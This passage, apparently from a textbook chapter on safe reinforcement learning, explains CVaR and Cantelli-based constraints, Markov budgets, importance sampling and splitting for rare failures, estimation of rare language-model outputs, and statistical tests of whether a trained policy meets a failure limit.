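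CVaR helps when the cost also measures how close an episode came to failure. For the stairwell, the designer could define a one-metre safety zone around the opening and let $C$ be the deepest intrusion into it during the episode. The robot falls when $C$ reaches 1 metre, so the designer sets $d$ slightly below 1 as a margin. Because $C$ is the largest value over all steps rather than a sum, a limit on CVaR covers the joint constraint without counting long failures several times. Suppose two policies each complete 1,000 crossings without a fall. Over its ten closest crossings, the first policy comes within 5 centimetres of the edge on average, and the second within 40. Their CVaRs at 1% are 0.95 and 0.60, although their failure counts are both zero.

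The measure helps only if near misses and failures have the same causes. If the robot falls mainly because a motor occasionally jams and drives it off course, its usual distance from the edge gives the optimizer little information about the risk.

### Training with a CVaR constraint

Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, developed policy-gradient methods for CVaR constraints. They treat $\nu$ as one more parameter to learn. With reward in place of their cost objective, the Lagrangian is

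$$L(\theta,\nu,\lambda)=J(\pi_\theta)-\lambda\Big(\nu+\frac1\delta\,\mathbb{E}\big[(C-\nu)^+\big]-d\Big).$$

The algorithm maximizes $L$ over $\theta$ and $\nu$ and minimizes it over $\lambda\ge0$. Each iteration runs a batch of episodes with the current policy and makes three updates:

1. **Threshold.** Move $\nu$ in proportion to $\lambda\,(\hat q/\delta-1)$, where $\hat q$ is the fraction of episodes that cost at least $\nu$.
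2. **Policy.** Move $\theta$ along the reward gradient minus $\frac{\lambda}{\delta}$ times the average of $(C-\nu)^+S(h)$, where $S(h)$ is the score function from the chapter on gradients.
3. **Multiplier.** Raise $\lambda$ if the estimate of $\nu+\mathbb{E}[(C-\nu)^+]/\delta$ exceeds $d$, and lower it otherwise.

Suppose the tail fraction is 1% and the batch has 1,000 episodes. The threshold $\nu$ rises if 15 episodes have costs above it and falls if only 5 do. It settles at the value-at-risk, where about 10 episodes have costs above it. An episode whose cost exceeds $\nu$ by 3 has three times the weight in the policy gradient of one whose cost exceeds it by 1, and episodes with costs below $\nu$ have no weight.

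The three step sizes shrink at different rates, so that $\nu$ adapts fastest, the policy more slowly and $\lambda$ slowest. The slower variables can therefore be treated as fixed in the proof while the faster ones settle. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* proves that the policy converges to a locally optimal one with probability 1, assuming finitely many states and actions, a bound on episode length, a smoothly parameterized policy and at least one policy that satisfies the constraint strictly. Before convergence, the threshold $\nu$ may be too high or too low, but the expression in the formula is at least as large as CVaR for every $\nu$, so a wrong threshold makes the constraint stricter, apart from sampling error.

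As in the exact method for total costs, the best policy depends on the cost accumulated so far. Chow and colleagues cite a result that some optimal policy for a CVaR constraint is deterministic and depends only on the time step, the current state and the accumulated cost, so they add the accumulated cost to the state. The term $(C-\nu)^+/\delta$ then becomes a final cost that depends only on the final state, and a critic can learn to predict it. This lets their actor-critic algorithms update at every time step instead of after several complete episodes.

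Chow and colleagues also adapted their algorithms to limit $\mathbb{P}(C\ge d)$ directly, with undiscounted costs. They tested them on an optimal stopping problem and on choosing online advertisements, where the goal was to keep worst-case revenue above a company's yearly target. CVaR suits revenue well because the size of a shortfall matters.

### Why most episodes drop out of the estimate

At the learned threshold, $(C-\nu)^+$ is zero in all but a fraction $\delta$ of episodes. With $\delta = 1\%$, ten of 1,000 simulated episodes contribute to the constraint gradient. Tangri and Calliess compare three constraints by the number of contributing episodes, which again determines the relative error of the gradient.

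| Constraint | Contributing episodes | Expected number in 1,000 episodes, general | If p = 0.01% and δ = 1% | If p = δ = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure indicator | Cost above $d$ | 1,000 × $p$ | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| CVaR | Cost above $\nu$ | 1,000 × $\delta$ | 10 | 0.1 |
| Cantelli | Any positive cost | 1,000 × $f$ | up to 1,000 | up to 1,000 |

Here $f$ is the probability that an episode has any cost. CVaR has an advantage over counting failures when the policy is much safer than its limit, because failures become rarer as the policy improves, while the worst 1% of episodes always make up 1% of the batch. This does not help when the limit is 1 in 10,000, because nine batches out of ten contain no episode from the worst 0.01%.

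A batch smaller than $1/\delta$ also makes the policy look safer than it is. On such a batch, the formula is minimized when $\nu$ equals the highest cost, so the estimated CVaR equals that cost too. If the cost is normally distributed, the highest cost in a batch of 100 episodes is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, while the true CVaR at a tail fraction of 0.1% is 3.37 above the mean. A policy that passes because its mean is 2.51 standard deviations below the threshold fails 0.6% of the time, six times the limit. To reduce this error, the learner can pool several batches or, as the next chapter explains, simulate high-cost episodes more often.

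### Using the mean and variance instead of the tail

Tangri and Calliess accept the extra caution of Cantelli's inequality in order to use the whole batch. Their method, Canary, enforces two conditions:

$$\Big(\frac1\delta-1\Big)\sigma^2\le(d-\mu)^2,\qquad \mu\le d .$$

The mean is an ordinary expected cost. To estimate the variance, Canary also needs the average of $C^2$, which it builds up step by step. If the accumulated cost is $y$ and the next step costs $c$, the square of the total grows by

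$$(y+c)^2-y^2=c^2+2yc .$$

With $y$ in the state, this increase is a normal per-step cost, so a standard critic can learn it.

Canary extends constrained policy optimization (CPO), which predicts how reward and cost will change and limits how far the policy can move in one update. Among the allowed updates that satisfy both the mean and variance conditions, Canary picks the one with the highest predicted reward. If no update satisfies both but the mean can get below $d$, it minimizes the violation of the variance condition. If the mean can't get below $d$, it reduces the mean. Tangri and Calliess prove a bound on how far one update can overshoot the conditions. The bound contains the factor $1/(1-\gamma_c)^2$, where $\gamma_c$ is the discount factor for costs. Their experiments set $\gamma_c=1$, which makes this factor infinite, so the bound guarantees nothing in those experiments.

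They tested five methods with a failure limit of 2% and trained each one 30 times per task. In EcoAnt, a four-legged robot must run fast on a limited energy budget. In PointGoal, a robot drives to a target among hazards, and in IcyLake, an agent crosses a small grid where each visit to an icy tile adds 1 to the cost. PPO has no constraint, and CPO limits the average of the failure indicator. CPPO and CVaR-CPO are later methods with CVaR constraints. CPPO adds a Lagrange multiplier to PPO, while CVaR-CPO combines CPO's updates with a critic that learns the whole distribution of costs. Each cell of the table gives the average failure probability in the second half of training, the share of runs in which that probability was within the limit, and the average reward.

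| Method | EcoAnt | PointGoal | IcyLake |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 69.4%, 0%, 1,321 | 51.2%, 0%, 69.0 | 30.8%, 0%, 1.00 |
| CPO | 3.0%, 0%, 203 | 6.0%, 0%, 12.1 | 4.1%, 7%, 0.96 |
| CPPO | 4.8%, 3%, 48 | 4.5%, 47%, 7.3 | 35.4%, 0%, 1.00 |
| CVaR-CPO | 3.8%, 0%, 123 | 1.5%, 87%, 6.4 | 2.0%, 53%, 0.93 |
| Canary | 0.2%, 100%, 81 | 1.1%, 87%, 4.0 | 1.6%, 87%, 0.67 |

Canary had the lowest failure probability in every task and met the limit in 82 of its 90 runs, but it gave up a lot of reward. In IcyLake, it earned 0.67, while CVaR-CPO earned 0.93 and failed 2.0% of the time on average. In PointGoal, CVaR-CPO met the limit as often as Canary did.

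Both CVaR methods exceeded the limit in EcoAnt. Any policy that satisfied their constraint would also have met the limit, so they must have estimated or enforced the constraint poorly. Each EcoAnt update used 20 parallel simulations of 100 steps, and even 20 complete episodes would include on average only 0.4 from the worst 2%. CPPO failed more often than unconstrained PPO in IcyLake, which suggests that it was not working properly there.

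The results do not show how much of Canary's safety comes from less noisy estimates and how much from a stricter target. In EcoAnt, CPO exceeded the limit by only one percentage point and earned two and a half times as much reward as Canary. Running CPO with a tighter limit, such as 1%, would be a fairer comparison.

Canary did not satisfy its own conditions in EcoAnt and PointGoal. At a 2% limit, Cantelli's inequality requires a gap of 7 standard deviations between the mean cost and the threshold. The median gaps were 6.1 and 5.0 standard deviations, which guarantee only that the failure probabilities are at most 2.6% and 3.8%. The policies still met the 2% limit because the inequality overstates the risk.

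These gaps also show the danger of assuming that costs are normally distributed. A normal distribution would predict failure probabilities of around one in a billion for EcoAnt and one in ten million for PointGoal. According to Tangri and Calliess, the actual rates were about two million and 30,000 times higher. In PointGoal, the actual failure rate of 1.1% was much closer to Cantelli's bound of 3.8% than to the normal prediction, so Cantelli's condition can be less conservative in practice than the table for normal costs suggests.

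In a separate test on IcyLake, the relative noise of the indicator and CVaR estimates grew as the limit shrank, while the relative noise of Canary's estimate stayed flat. This stability depends on costs being common. If only failures have a cost, $f$ equals $p$ and Canary has as little data as a method that counts failures.

Rare, very large costs can make the Cantelli test pass an unsafe policy, even when every episode has some cost. Suppose crossings normally cost about 10 with a standard deviation of 1, but one in 5,000 costs 1,000. The threshold is 200 and the failure limit is 1 in 10,000, so the policy fails at twice the allowed rate. A batch of 1,000 crossings contains no disaster 82% of the time. In such a batch, the mean cost is about 190 standard deviations below the threshold. Cantelli requires only 100, so the policy passes. With the true standard deviation of about 14, it would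 clearly fail. Tangri and Calliess's analysis excludes such cases by assuming that costs do not become more uneven as failures become rarer. Canary can use information from ordinary episodes, but it cannot detect a kind of disaster that the batch does not contain.

### The reward lost to a Markov budget

Lu and Yi measured the reward lost by using a Markov budget when the model is known, which rules out sampling noise. They simulated a controller that chooses when to charge and discharge a battery in the IEEE 14-bus system, a standard test network with 14 connection points. The reward is the normalized operating benefit, and the safety cost measures how badly the most heavily loaded power line is overloaded. The discounted total cost may exceed 0.30 with a probability of at most 15%. Markov's inequality turns this into a budget of $0.15\times0.30=0.045$ on the average cost.

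The candidates were 144 policies based on simple charging thresholds and one that always leaves the battery idle.

| Constraint | Best return | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Chance constraint, one policy | 4.46376 | |
| Markov budget, random choice between policies | 4.45525 | 0.19% |
| Markov budget, one policy | 4.45213 | 0.26% |

A loss of 0.00851, or 0.19%, is very small for the crudest of the bounds. The percentage depends partly on Lu and Yi's choice of reward, because adding a constant to every step's reward would change it. The comparison also allows random choices under the Markov budget but not under the chance constraint, where they might earn more than 4.46376 and so make the loss larger.

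The Markov budget did not make learning easier either. When Lu and Yi estimated the network model from samples, their chance-constrained method found the best policy in all 60 trials with 5,000 samples for each state-action pair. The budget method returned no policy with 10,000 or fewer, because its conservative estimate of the average cost was above 0.045 for every candidate.

The loss was much larger in their synthetic problem with eight decision states. After learning from 8 million samples per state and action, the budget method earned 3.91 on average, 11% less than the 4.40 of the best deterministic policy under the chance constraint. An episode failed if it entered a bad state within the first 13 steps, which added between 0.51 and 1 to its discounted cost, above the threshold of 0.50. A failure at step 5, for example, added 0.77. If every failure added that much, the budget of $0.13\times0.50=0.065$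 would allow at most 8.4% of episodes to fail instead of 13%.

With a small failure limit, even ordinary costs can exceed the budget. If the battery's failure limit were 1 in 10,000 instead of 15%, the average cost would have to stay below 0.00003. A harmless overload of 0.01, a thirtieth of the threshold, in one episode out of 300 would push the average above that limit.

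## Sampling rare failures more often during training

Importance sampling runs episodes in a simulation altered to make failures common, then multiplies each result by a weight that corrects for the change. In favourable cases, a thousand such episodes give as precise an estimate of the failure probability as a million ordinary ones. But if the altered simulation leaves out some ways to fail, the estimate is usually too low, and training can produce a policy that exceeds the failure limit.

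### Correcting for altered probabilities

As before, $P_\theta(h)$ is the probability of trajectory $h$ under the policy, $F(h)$ is its failure indicator and $S(h)$ its score. Let $Q(h)$ be the probability of the same trajectory in the altered simulation. Multiplying and dividing by $Q(h)$ gives

$$p=\sum_h Q(h)\,\frac{P_\theta(h)}{Q(h)}\,F(h)=\mathbb{E}_Q\big[w(h)F(h)\big],\qquad w(h)=\frac{P_\theta(h)}{Q(h)} .$$

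The same step turns the score-function gradient into

$$\nabla_\theta\,p=\mathbb{E}_Q\big[w(h)\,F(h)\,S(h)\big].$$

Both formulas are exact as long as every failure that can really happen can also happen in the altered simulation. The designer may change the disturbances, the starting states or the policy's choices. Anything left unchanged has the same probability in $P_\theta$ and $Q$, so it cancels out of the weight.

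Suppose the robot takes the route beside the stairwell in half of its crossings and the route along the wall in the rest. A motor jams in one crossing out of 10,000, and a jam makes the robot fall if it is beside the stairwell. The failure probability is therefore 0.00005. The designer raises the jam probability in the simulator from 0.0001 to 0.1. An episode with a jam then has a weight of $0.0001/0.1=0.001$, and an episode without one has a weight of $0.9999/0.9\approx1.11$.

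A typical batch of 1,000 altered episodes contains 50 falls, so the estimated probability of a fall is $50\times0.001/1{,}000=0.00005$. Each fall follows a choice with a score of 0.5, so the estimated gradient is 0.000025, which is also its exact value. Both estimates have a relative error of about 14%. Ordinary sampling would need about 1.05 million episodes for the same accuracy, and 95% of ordinary batches of 1,000 would contain no falls.

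The learner can use the same batch to estimate the reward gradient. The 900 or so episodes without a jam have nearly equal weights, so little information about ordinary driving is lost. If the designer raised the jam probability to 0.99, there would be ten times as many falls, but only about ten episodes without a jam, each with a weight of 100. It would then be better to estimate the reward from a separate, ordinary batch.

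### The ideal distribution

The best sampling distribution for estimating $p$ is the distribution of episodes given failure:

$$Q^*(h)=\frac{P_\theta(h)F(h)}{p}.$$

Every episode then fails and has weight $p$, so a single episode gives $p$ exactly. But calculating that weight requires already knowing $p$.

Simulating from $Q^*$ step by step requires even more. Let $v(s)$ denote the probability that an episode now in state $s$ ends in failure, where the state includes the failure flag. The ideal simulation multiplies the probability of each next state $s'$ by $v(s')$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. It adjusts the policy's action probabilities in the same way. In the example, it would always send the robot along the stairwell and always jam the motor. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, point out the same circularity for language models,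 because the value of $v$ at the start of a text is the unknown probability being estimated.

An approximate $v$ is still useful because the weights correct for its errors. *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (2021) treats the failure probability as a value function and learns to shift the simulation towards the ideal distribution.

Even ideal sampling leaves some noise in the gradient estimate, because failed episodes have different scores. With $N$ episodes, the relative squared error is $(\kappa-1)/N$, where $\kappa$ measures how much those scores vary, as in the chapter on small failure probabilities. For that chapter's 100-move robot, $\kappa=100$, so an estimate within 10% would take 9,900 ideally sampled episodes instead of 100 million ordinary ones.

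### Making known hazards more frequent

The jam example resembles the method in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events* (Frank, Mannor and Precup, 2008). The paper studies hazards that strike regardless of what the agent does, such as gusts of wind or broken network links. The method needs the hazard's true probability $\varepsilon$ and a simulator in which the designer can set a different probability $\hat\varepsilon$. It weights each transition by $\varepsilon/\hat\varepsilon$ if the hazard strikes and by $(1-\varepsilon)/(1-\hat\varepsilon)$ if it does not. The algorithm starts with $\hat\varepsilon=1/2$ and adjusts it to match the hazard's share of the value being estimated.

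The first test of the new algorithm used random Markov chains with ten ordinary states and a hazard of probability 0.001. The comparison method was temporal-difference (TD) learning, which updates the value of each state from the estimated value of the next one. TD learning received 2,300 times as many transitions as the new algorithm, but its estimates were still less accurate. The new algorithm also nearly matched an earlier method that requires knowing and controlling every transition probability.

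The second test was a simulated telecommunications network with nine links between ten cities. Each link failed about once in 1,460 days. Frank and colleagues give the daily probability of at least one failure as 0.00896, although nine independent links with that failure rate would give 0.0062. Their algorithm raised this probability to 0.155, so each link failed about every 54 days. The algorithm's value estimate settled quickly, while TD learning was noisy and reached the same value only in longer runs. The speed matters because each episode simulated ten years of traffic.

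Both tests evaluated a fixed policy, but *FIRE* (2022) applies the same idea while the policy is still changing. Its algorithm plans where to run and back up services on servers that occasionally fail. It uses Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action and gradually improves the policy. During training, it simulates server failures more often than they really occur and weights each transition to compensate.

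### The cross-entropy method

Often the designer doesn't know which disturbances to change or by how much. The cross-entropy method starts with a family of distributions $Q_\phi$ and picks the parameters $\phi$ that maximize

$$\sum_i w(h_i)\,F(h_i)\,\log Q_\phi(h_i),$$

where the $h_i$ are episodes already simulated. This fits the sampling distribution to the failures found so far. If there are none yet, the method first fits it to the episodes that came closest to failing, then repeats the process from there.

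Suppose one gust hits the robot during each crossing. The gust's sideways force has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the robot falls if the force exceeds 4, which happens in about 3 crossings out of 100,000. The method changes only the mean of this distribution. With many episodes per round, it would proceed as follows.

| Round | Mean force in the simulation | Episodes used for the fit | New mean |
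|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Strongest 10%, force above 1.28 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 1.75 | Strongest 10%, force above 3.04 | 3.32 |
| 3 | 3.32 | Falls, force above 4 | 4.23 |

In the final simulation, the robot falls in 59% of crossings, and 1,000 crossings give an estimate of the failure probability with a relative error of 7%. Ordinary sampling would need about 7 million crossings for the same accuracy.

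A long episode contains many disturbances, and the best way to alter each one depends on the current state. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* therefore learns a state-dependent sampling distribution by minimizing its distance from a target distribution over whole trajectories. Its two algorithms resemble ordinary policy-gradient and value-based reinforcement learning, and are more accurate than several baselines on a control task.

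### Restarting episodes close to failure

Splitting runs extra copies of episodes that come close to failure, without changing the simulated probabilities. In the earlier case, the robot reaches a tile beside the edge row in one crossing out of 100 and falls from there one time in 100. In 1,000 crossings, it reaches the tile about ten times. If the simulator saves its state each time and restarts 100 times from each saved state, about ten of the 1,000 continuations end in a fall. The estimate is $0.01\times0.01=0.0001$, with a relative error of about 46%. Ordinary sampling would need about 48,000 crossings for the same accuracy.

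With more levels, the method can reach much smaller probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, describe the general form. If $s$ is a score that measures how close an episode came to failing, and failure means reaching the last level $L_K$, then

$$p=\prod_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{P}\big(s\ge L_k\mid s\ge L_{k-1}\big).$$

Adaptive multilevel splitting sets each level from the scores of the current samples. It discards the samples below the level, copies the rest, and randomly changes the copies so that they do not stay identical. If 10% of the samples pass each level, four levels are enough to estimate a probability of 0.0001.

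*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that keeps the number of running samples fixed. It sorts unfinished samples into groups and divides each group's total weight equally among its copies. In the robot example, the ten episodes at the tile have a total weight of 0.01. The algorithm could replace them with 500 copies that weigh 0.00002 each, and reduce the other 990 episodes to 500 that weigh 0.00198 each. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average for any choice of groups, although a poor choice makes it noisier.

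Splitting requires a simulator that can save and restore its state, and it cannot find failures that happen without warning, such as a sudden motor jam. It also improves the gradient estimate less than the probability estimate, because all the falls in the example descend from about ten arrivals at the tile and so contain only about ten independent records of the moves that led there.

### Failure predictors and warning signals

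A learned failure predictor approximates $v$. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) trains one to estimate how likely an agent is to fail from given starting conditions. A finished agent may fail too rarely to provide training data, so the method can also reuse data gathered while the agent was still learning. Searching where the predicted risk was high found failures with 198 and 3,100 times fewer samples in two tests. Those figures are for finding a failure, which is easier than estimating how often failures happen, because a predictor can lead quickly to the most obvious failure even if it assigns low risk to all the others.

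TD learning can also help estimate $v$, because it pools data from all episodes that pass through the same state. *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction* shows that, for Markov chains with finitely many states, least-squares TD can estimate very small values to a given relative accuracy far more efficiently than counting outcomes can.

Splitting and the early rounds of the cross-entropy method need a graded warning signal, such as the robot's smallest distance from the stairwell. Many failures have no obvious graded signal. For example, an AI agent either deletes important data or doesn't, and training a predictor on such outcomes requires examples of failure. Yang and colleagues therefore guide their search with a separate, smoothly varying signal. This signal can be an imperfect match for the failure because it only affects where the method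 samples, and a yes-or-no test still determines what counts as a failure.

Another approach is to train on many thresholds at once. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Bagnell, Schneider and Zanette, 2026) maximizes the log-probability that the reward exceeds a randomly chosen threshold. The lower thresholds provide information even when no episode reaches the higher ones. This helped policies learn from rare successes in tasks such as maze navigation and code optimization. The method may not work as well for rare failures, because lowering the probability of a small cost does not always lower the probability of a disaster.

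### Weights that explode over long episodes

An episode's weight is the product of one factor per altered step, so small changes to each step can produce very uneven weights. Suppose the robot's wheels slip on 1% of steps, and the designer raises this to 10% throughout a 100-step crossing. Each slip multiplies the weight by 0.1, and each step without a slip multiplies it by 1.1. A typical altered crossing has ten slips and a weight of about 0.0000005. A crossing without slips has a weight of about 13,800 but happens only about once in 38,000 altered crossings. The expected weight is 1, but the average over a batch of 1,000 crossings will usually be far lower.

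The average squared weight measures how much information is lost. Here it is about 5,500, so 1,000 altered crossings give less information than one ordinary crossing about a quantity that does not depend on the slips. If the designer only doubled the slip rate, the average squared weight would be 1.7. Changing the slip rate only near the stairwell, where slips cause falls, is better still because the other steps then cancel out of the weight.

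*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) shows why researchers still accept this risk. Its baseline policy for the Go2 robot failed in about 3.6 of every 10,000 simulated runs, so observing 100 failures would have taken about 280,000 ordinary runs. Its estimator multiplies the weights of all steps when the method alters a whole run, but uses only one weight when the method alters just the starting state.

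Mixing the original and altered simulations can limit the weights. Suppose the simulator runs each episode in the original simulation with probability 10% and in the altered one otherwise. Every trajectory then has at least a tenth of its original probability, so no weight can exceed 10. The simulator has to choose once for the whole episode, because choosing again at every step would allow a factor of up to 10 per step, which gives no useful limit over 100 steps.

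### Failures that the sampler misses

In the gust example, suppose the designer overlooked that an equally strong gust from the other side also makes the robot fall. The true failure probability is then twice as high. The fitted simulation, with a mean force of 4.23, produces a gust below −4 about once in $10^{16}$ crossings. Such a crossing would have a weight of about 165 billion, so the estimator is still correct on average. In practice, every batch gives an estimate of about half the true value, while the error estimated from the variation between batches is only 7%.

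Yang and colleagues warn that optimizing the sampler can itself cause this problem by concentrating samples on a few easily found failures. They therefore measure how many orders of magnitude separate the estimate from the true probability in 95% of repeated runs. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* combines several sampling distributions so that each can cover a different kind of failure.

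An overlooked failure does more harm in training than in testing. If the simulation contains strong gusts from one side only, the learner can lower its estimate of $p$ by moving the robot to a place where those gusts are harmless, even if gusts from the other side are more dangerous there. The true failure probability then rises while the estimate falls. Running some episodes of every batch in the original simulation makes it possible to encounter the missing failures, although it would still take many batches to find a rare one.

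### When the policy changes

As the policy improves, it fails in different ways, and an altered simulation that used to be efficient can become almost useless. Suppose the robot learns to take the stairwell route in only 1% of crossings instead of half. With jams still simulated at 10%, a batch of 1,000 episodes contains about one fall instead of 50. The weights correct for the altered jam rate, and the robot's choices come from the current policy, so the estimate is still correct on average, but it is very noisy.

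The designer can fix this by also changing how often the simulation picks each route. If it sends the robot along the stairwell half the time, the weight of each of those episodes is multiplied by a further $0.01/0.5=0.02$. A batch then contains about 50 falls again, each with a weight of 0.00002, and gives the correct failure probability of one in a million.

Old episodes also need reweighting for the change in policy, which makes their weights even more uneven. An outdated failure predictor is a more serious problem when it replaces the real outcomes than when it is only used to choose which episodes to simulate, because the weights correct its errors only in the second case. In the first, the errors enter the gradient uncorrected.

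### Starting with a loose limit

As the chapter on CVaR explained, a CVaR constraint on falls has zero gradient while the robot falls more often than the limit allows. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves a general version of this result, which it calls "blindness to success." Good episodes do not affect the update because they lie outside the tail.

A schedule avoids the problem by starting with a larger tail fraction. If the robot falls in half its crossings, a fraction of 60% gives the failure indicator a CVaR of $0.5/0.6\approx0.83$, which decreases as the robot improves. The designer can reduce the fraction to 10% once the robot fails in fewer than 10% of crossings, and continue in the same way towards 1%. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* combines a softened risk level with cross-entropy sampling in an algorithm called Cross-entropy Soft-Risk. The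 softened risk level lets successful episodes contribute to the gradient, while the cross-entropy sampling still provides enough difficult ones.

There is less reason to use a schedule when the algorithm limits the failure probability $p$ directly. The gradient of $p$ does not depend on the limit $\delta$, so a strict limit does not remove it. A loose initial limit can still keep the Lagrange multiplier from growing too large while an untrained policy fails often, much like the integral separation used by Peng and colleagues. The proof about blindness does not cover this case. A schedule does not make failures more common at the end of training, so a final limit of 1 in 10,000 still requires altered sampling or very large batches.

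### Rare outputs of language models

Language models have become a major test case for these methods because they answer so many requests that even very unlikely outputs occur. A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, estimated how likely a random input is to make the model choose a particular next token. The model itself was deterministic. They compared four methods:

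- **Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling** makes input tokens more common if they tend to raise the model's score for the target token, treating each position separately.
- **Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling** takes a random walk through complete inputs, so it can find combinations of tokens that work together.
- **Quadratic Logit Decomposition** splits the model's internal activations into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs as if they were independent. This turns $n$ samples into $n^2$ artificial ones.
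- **Gaussian Logit Difference** fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score.

"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" tested its methods on three small models with one, two and four layers, using eight kinds of input and 256 target tokens for each. The true probabilities ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000, based on more than 4 billion random inputs. Each method could run the model only about 65,000 times. The two importance-sampling methods did best. The one that uses a random walk did better on larger models, where interactions between tokens probably matter more. Quadratic Logit Decomposition came next, and fitting a normal distribution was barely better than always giving the same estimate.

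The ranking of the methods depends on the error measure. Importance sampling often found no input that produced the target token, so it estimated a probability of zero. Wu and Hilton's error measure is undefined at zero, so they first adjusted each method's estimates using the known true probabilities, which would not be available in practice. Parulekar and Liu repeated the comparison with an error measure that accepts zeros, and added a splitting method that works on the model's activations. This method tracks how close the model is to producing the target token by the gap between that token's score and the highest other score. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, splitting did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with Quadratic Logit Decomposition on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, Quadratic Logit Decomposition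 did better because it tends to overestimate.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) instead fix the input and study the randomness in the model's answers, which is closer to the case of a policy that chooses its actions at random. They asked five models 313 harmful questions. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions when it gave only its single most likely answer, and at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when it gave 10,000 random answers per question. To estimate the probability of a harmful answer, they shift the model's internal activations to make such answers more likely, choose the settings with the cross-entropy method, and reweight the answers. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. To keep the weights from becoming too extreme, they can let the unaltered model finish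 an answer after the first few tokens.

Yang and colleagues instead train an altered copy of the model to produce the rare output. They tested more than 300 outputs on two models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. In one group of tests, with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, including the compute used to train the copy. But for the smaller model and probabilities below one in 10 million, estimates from 128 samples had an average 95th-percentile error of 1.2 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 16. Estimates this rough can distinguish one in a million from one in a billion, but they are not precise enough to hold a policy close to a failure limit.

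*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) studies how risk grows as a model receives more requests. It estimates the probability of a bad answer for each of many requests and extrapolates from the largest values. The highest probability seen so far can serve as a warning signal during deployment.

### Training against an estimated probability

Wu and Hilton want to reduce the probability of rare outputs as well as estimate it. If the estimate is a differentiable function of the model's parameters, gradient descent can reduce it. With importance sampling, this means finding inputs that cause the output and training on them, which is essentially adversarial training and depends on being able to find such inputs. Methods that extrapolate from activations might work without any examples. Wu and Hilton illustrate this possibility with SHA-256, a scrambling function used in cryptography.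 Finding an input that gives a chosen output is computationally infeasible, but the output's probability is easy to estimate by treating the function as random.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, take this idea further for simple neural networks with random weights. Their method calculates from the weights how the distribution of activations changes from layer to layer, without running any inputs through the network. On networks with 256 units per layer, they compared it with ordinary sampling using a similar amount of computation, which allowed 5,695 samples. The method's relative error was below 30% for probabilities of around one in 600,000, which ordinary sampling would almost always estimate as zero.

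They also used such estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. This worked, but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, and the test did not involve rare failures. The method has good guarantees only for networks with random weights, and training changes those weights. It also needs a mathematical description of the inputs, which a robot simulator does not usually provide.

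## Checking that a trained policy meets the limit

The failure rate measured during training is usually lower than the selected policy's true failure probability. Running the finished policy on new episodes removes this bias. For a limit of 1 in 10,000, about 30,000 new episodes without a failure give 95% confidence that the policy meets the limit, if the test conditions match deployment conditions.

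### Why training results look too good

Suppose the failure limit is 0.01% and training saves 100 versions of the robot's policy, each of which fails in 0.05% of crossings, five times the limit. The designer simulates 5,000 crossings with each version. Each version has an 8% chance of completing them all without a failure, so about eight of the 100 will. If the designer keeps one of these, its measured failure rate is zero even though its true rate is 0.05%.

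Choosing by reward makes the problem worse, because risky policies tend to earn more. Suppose 50 versions earn 90 points and fail in 0.005% of crossings, while the other 50 earn 95 points and fail in 0.05%. The designer keeps the highest-earning version with no failures in 5,000 crossings. There is a 98.6% chance that at least one of the risky versions has no failures, so the designer almost always keeps a risky one.

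The same bias can arise within a single training run. An algorithm that trains on a fixed set of simulated disturbances fits the policy to those disturbances. Particle control, for example, exceeded its failure limit in the underwater-vehicle test after planning against only 20 disturbances. Drawing new episodes for every update reduces this effect, but the designer still tends to stop training when the recent results look good. Lu and Yi note that a test designed for one fixed policy is not valid for a policy chosen after looking at the test data.

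### How many new episodes a test needs

If a policy's failure probability is above $\delta$, its chance of completing $N$ new episodes without a failure is less than $(1-\delta)^N$. To keep this chance below $\zeta$, the designer needs

$$N\ \ge\ \frac{\ln(1/\zeta)}{-\ln(1-\delta)}\ \approx\ \frac{\ln(1/\zeta)}{\delta}.$$

For $\delta=0.0001$ and $\zeta=0.05$, this gives 29,956 episodes. The 95% confidence means that a policy that breaks the limit passes the test at most 5% of the time. The probability that a passing policy meets the limit need not be 95%, because it also depends on how many bad policies the designer submits.

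This test rejects many policies that meet the limit. A policy that fails half as often as the limit allows has only a 22% chance of passing. The designer can raise this chance by running more episodes and accepting a few failures. The Clopper–Pearson bound determines exactly how many failures are acceptable. For $k$ failures in $N$ episodes, the bound is the failure probability at which a policy would have a $\zeta$ chance of failing $k$ times or fewer. The policy passes if this bound is at most $\delta$.

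| Failures accepted | Episodes needed | Chance of passing at half the limit | Chance of passing at a tenth of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,956 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | about 47,400 | 31% | 92% |
| 5 | about 105,000 | 57% | over 99.9% |
| 22 | about 314,000 | 95% | over 99.9% |

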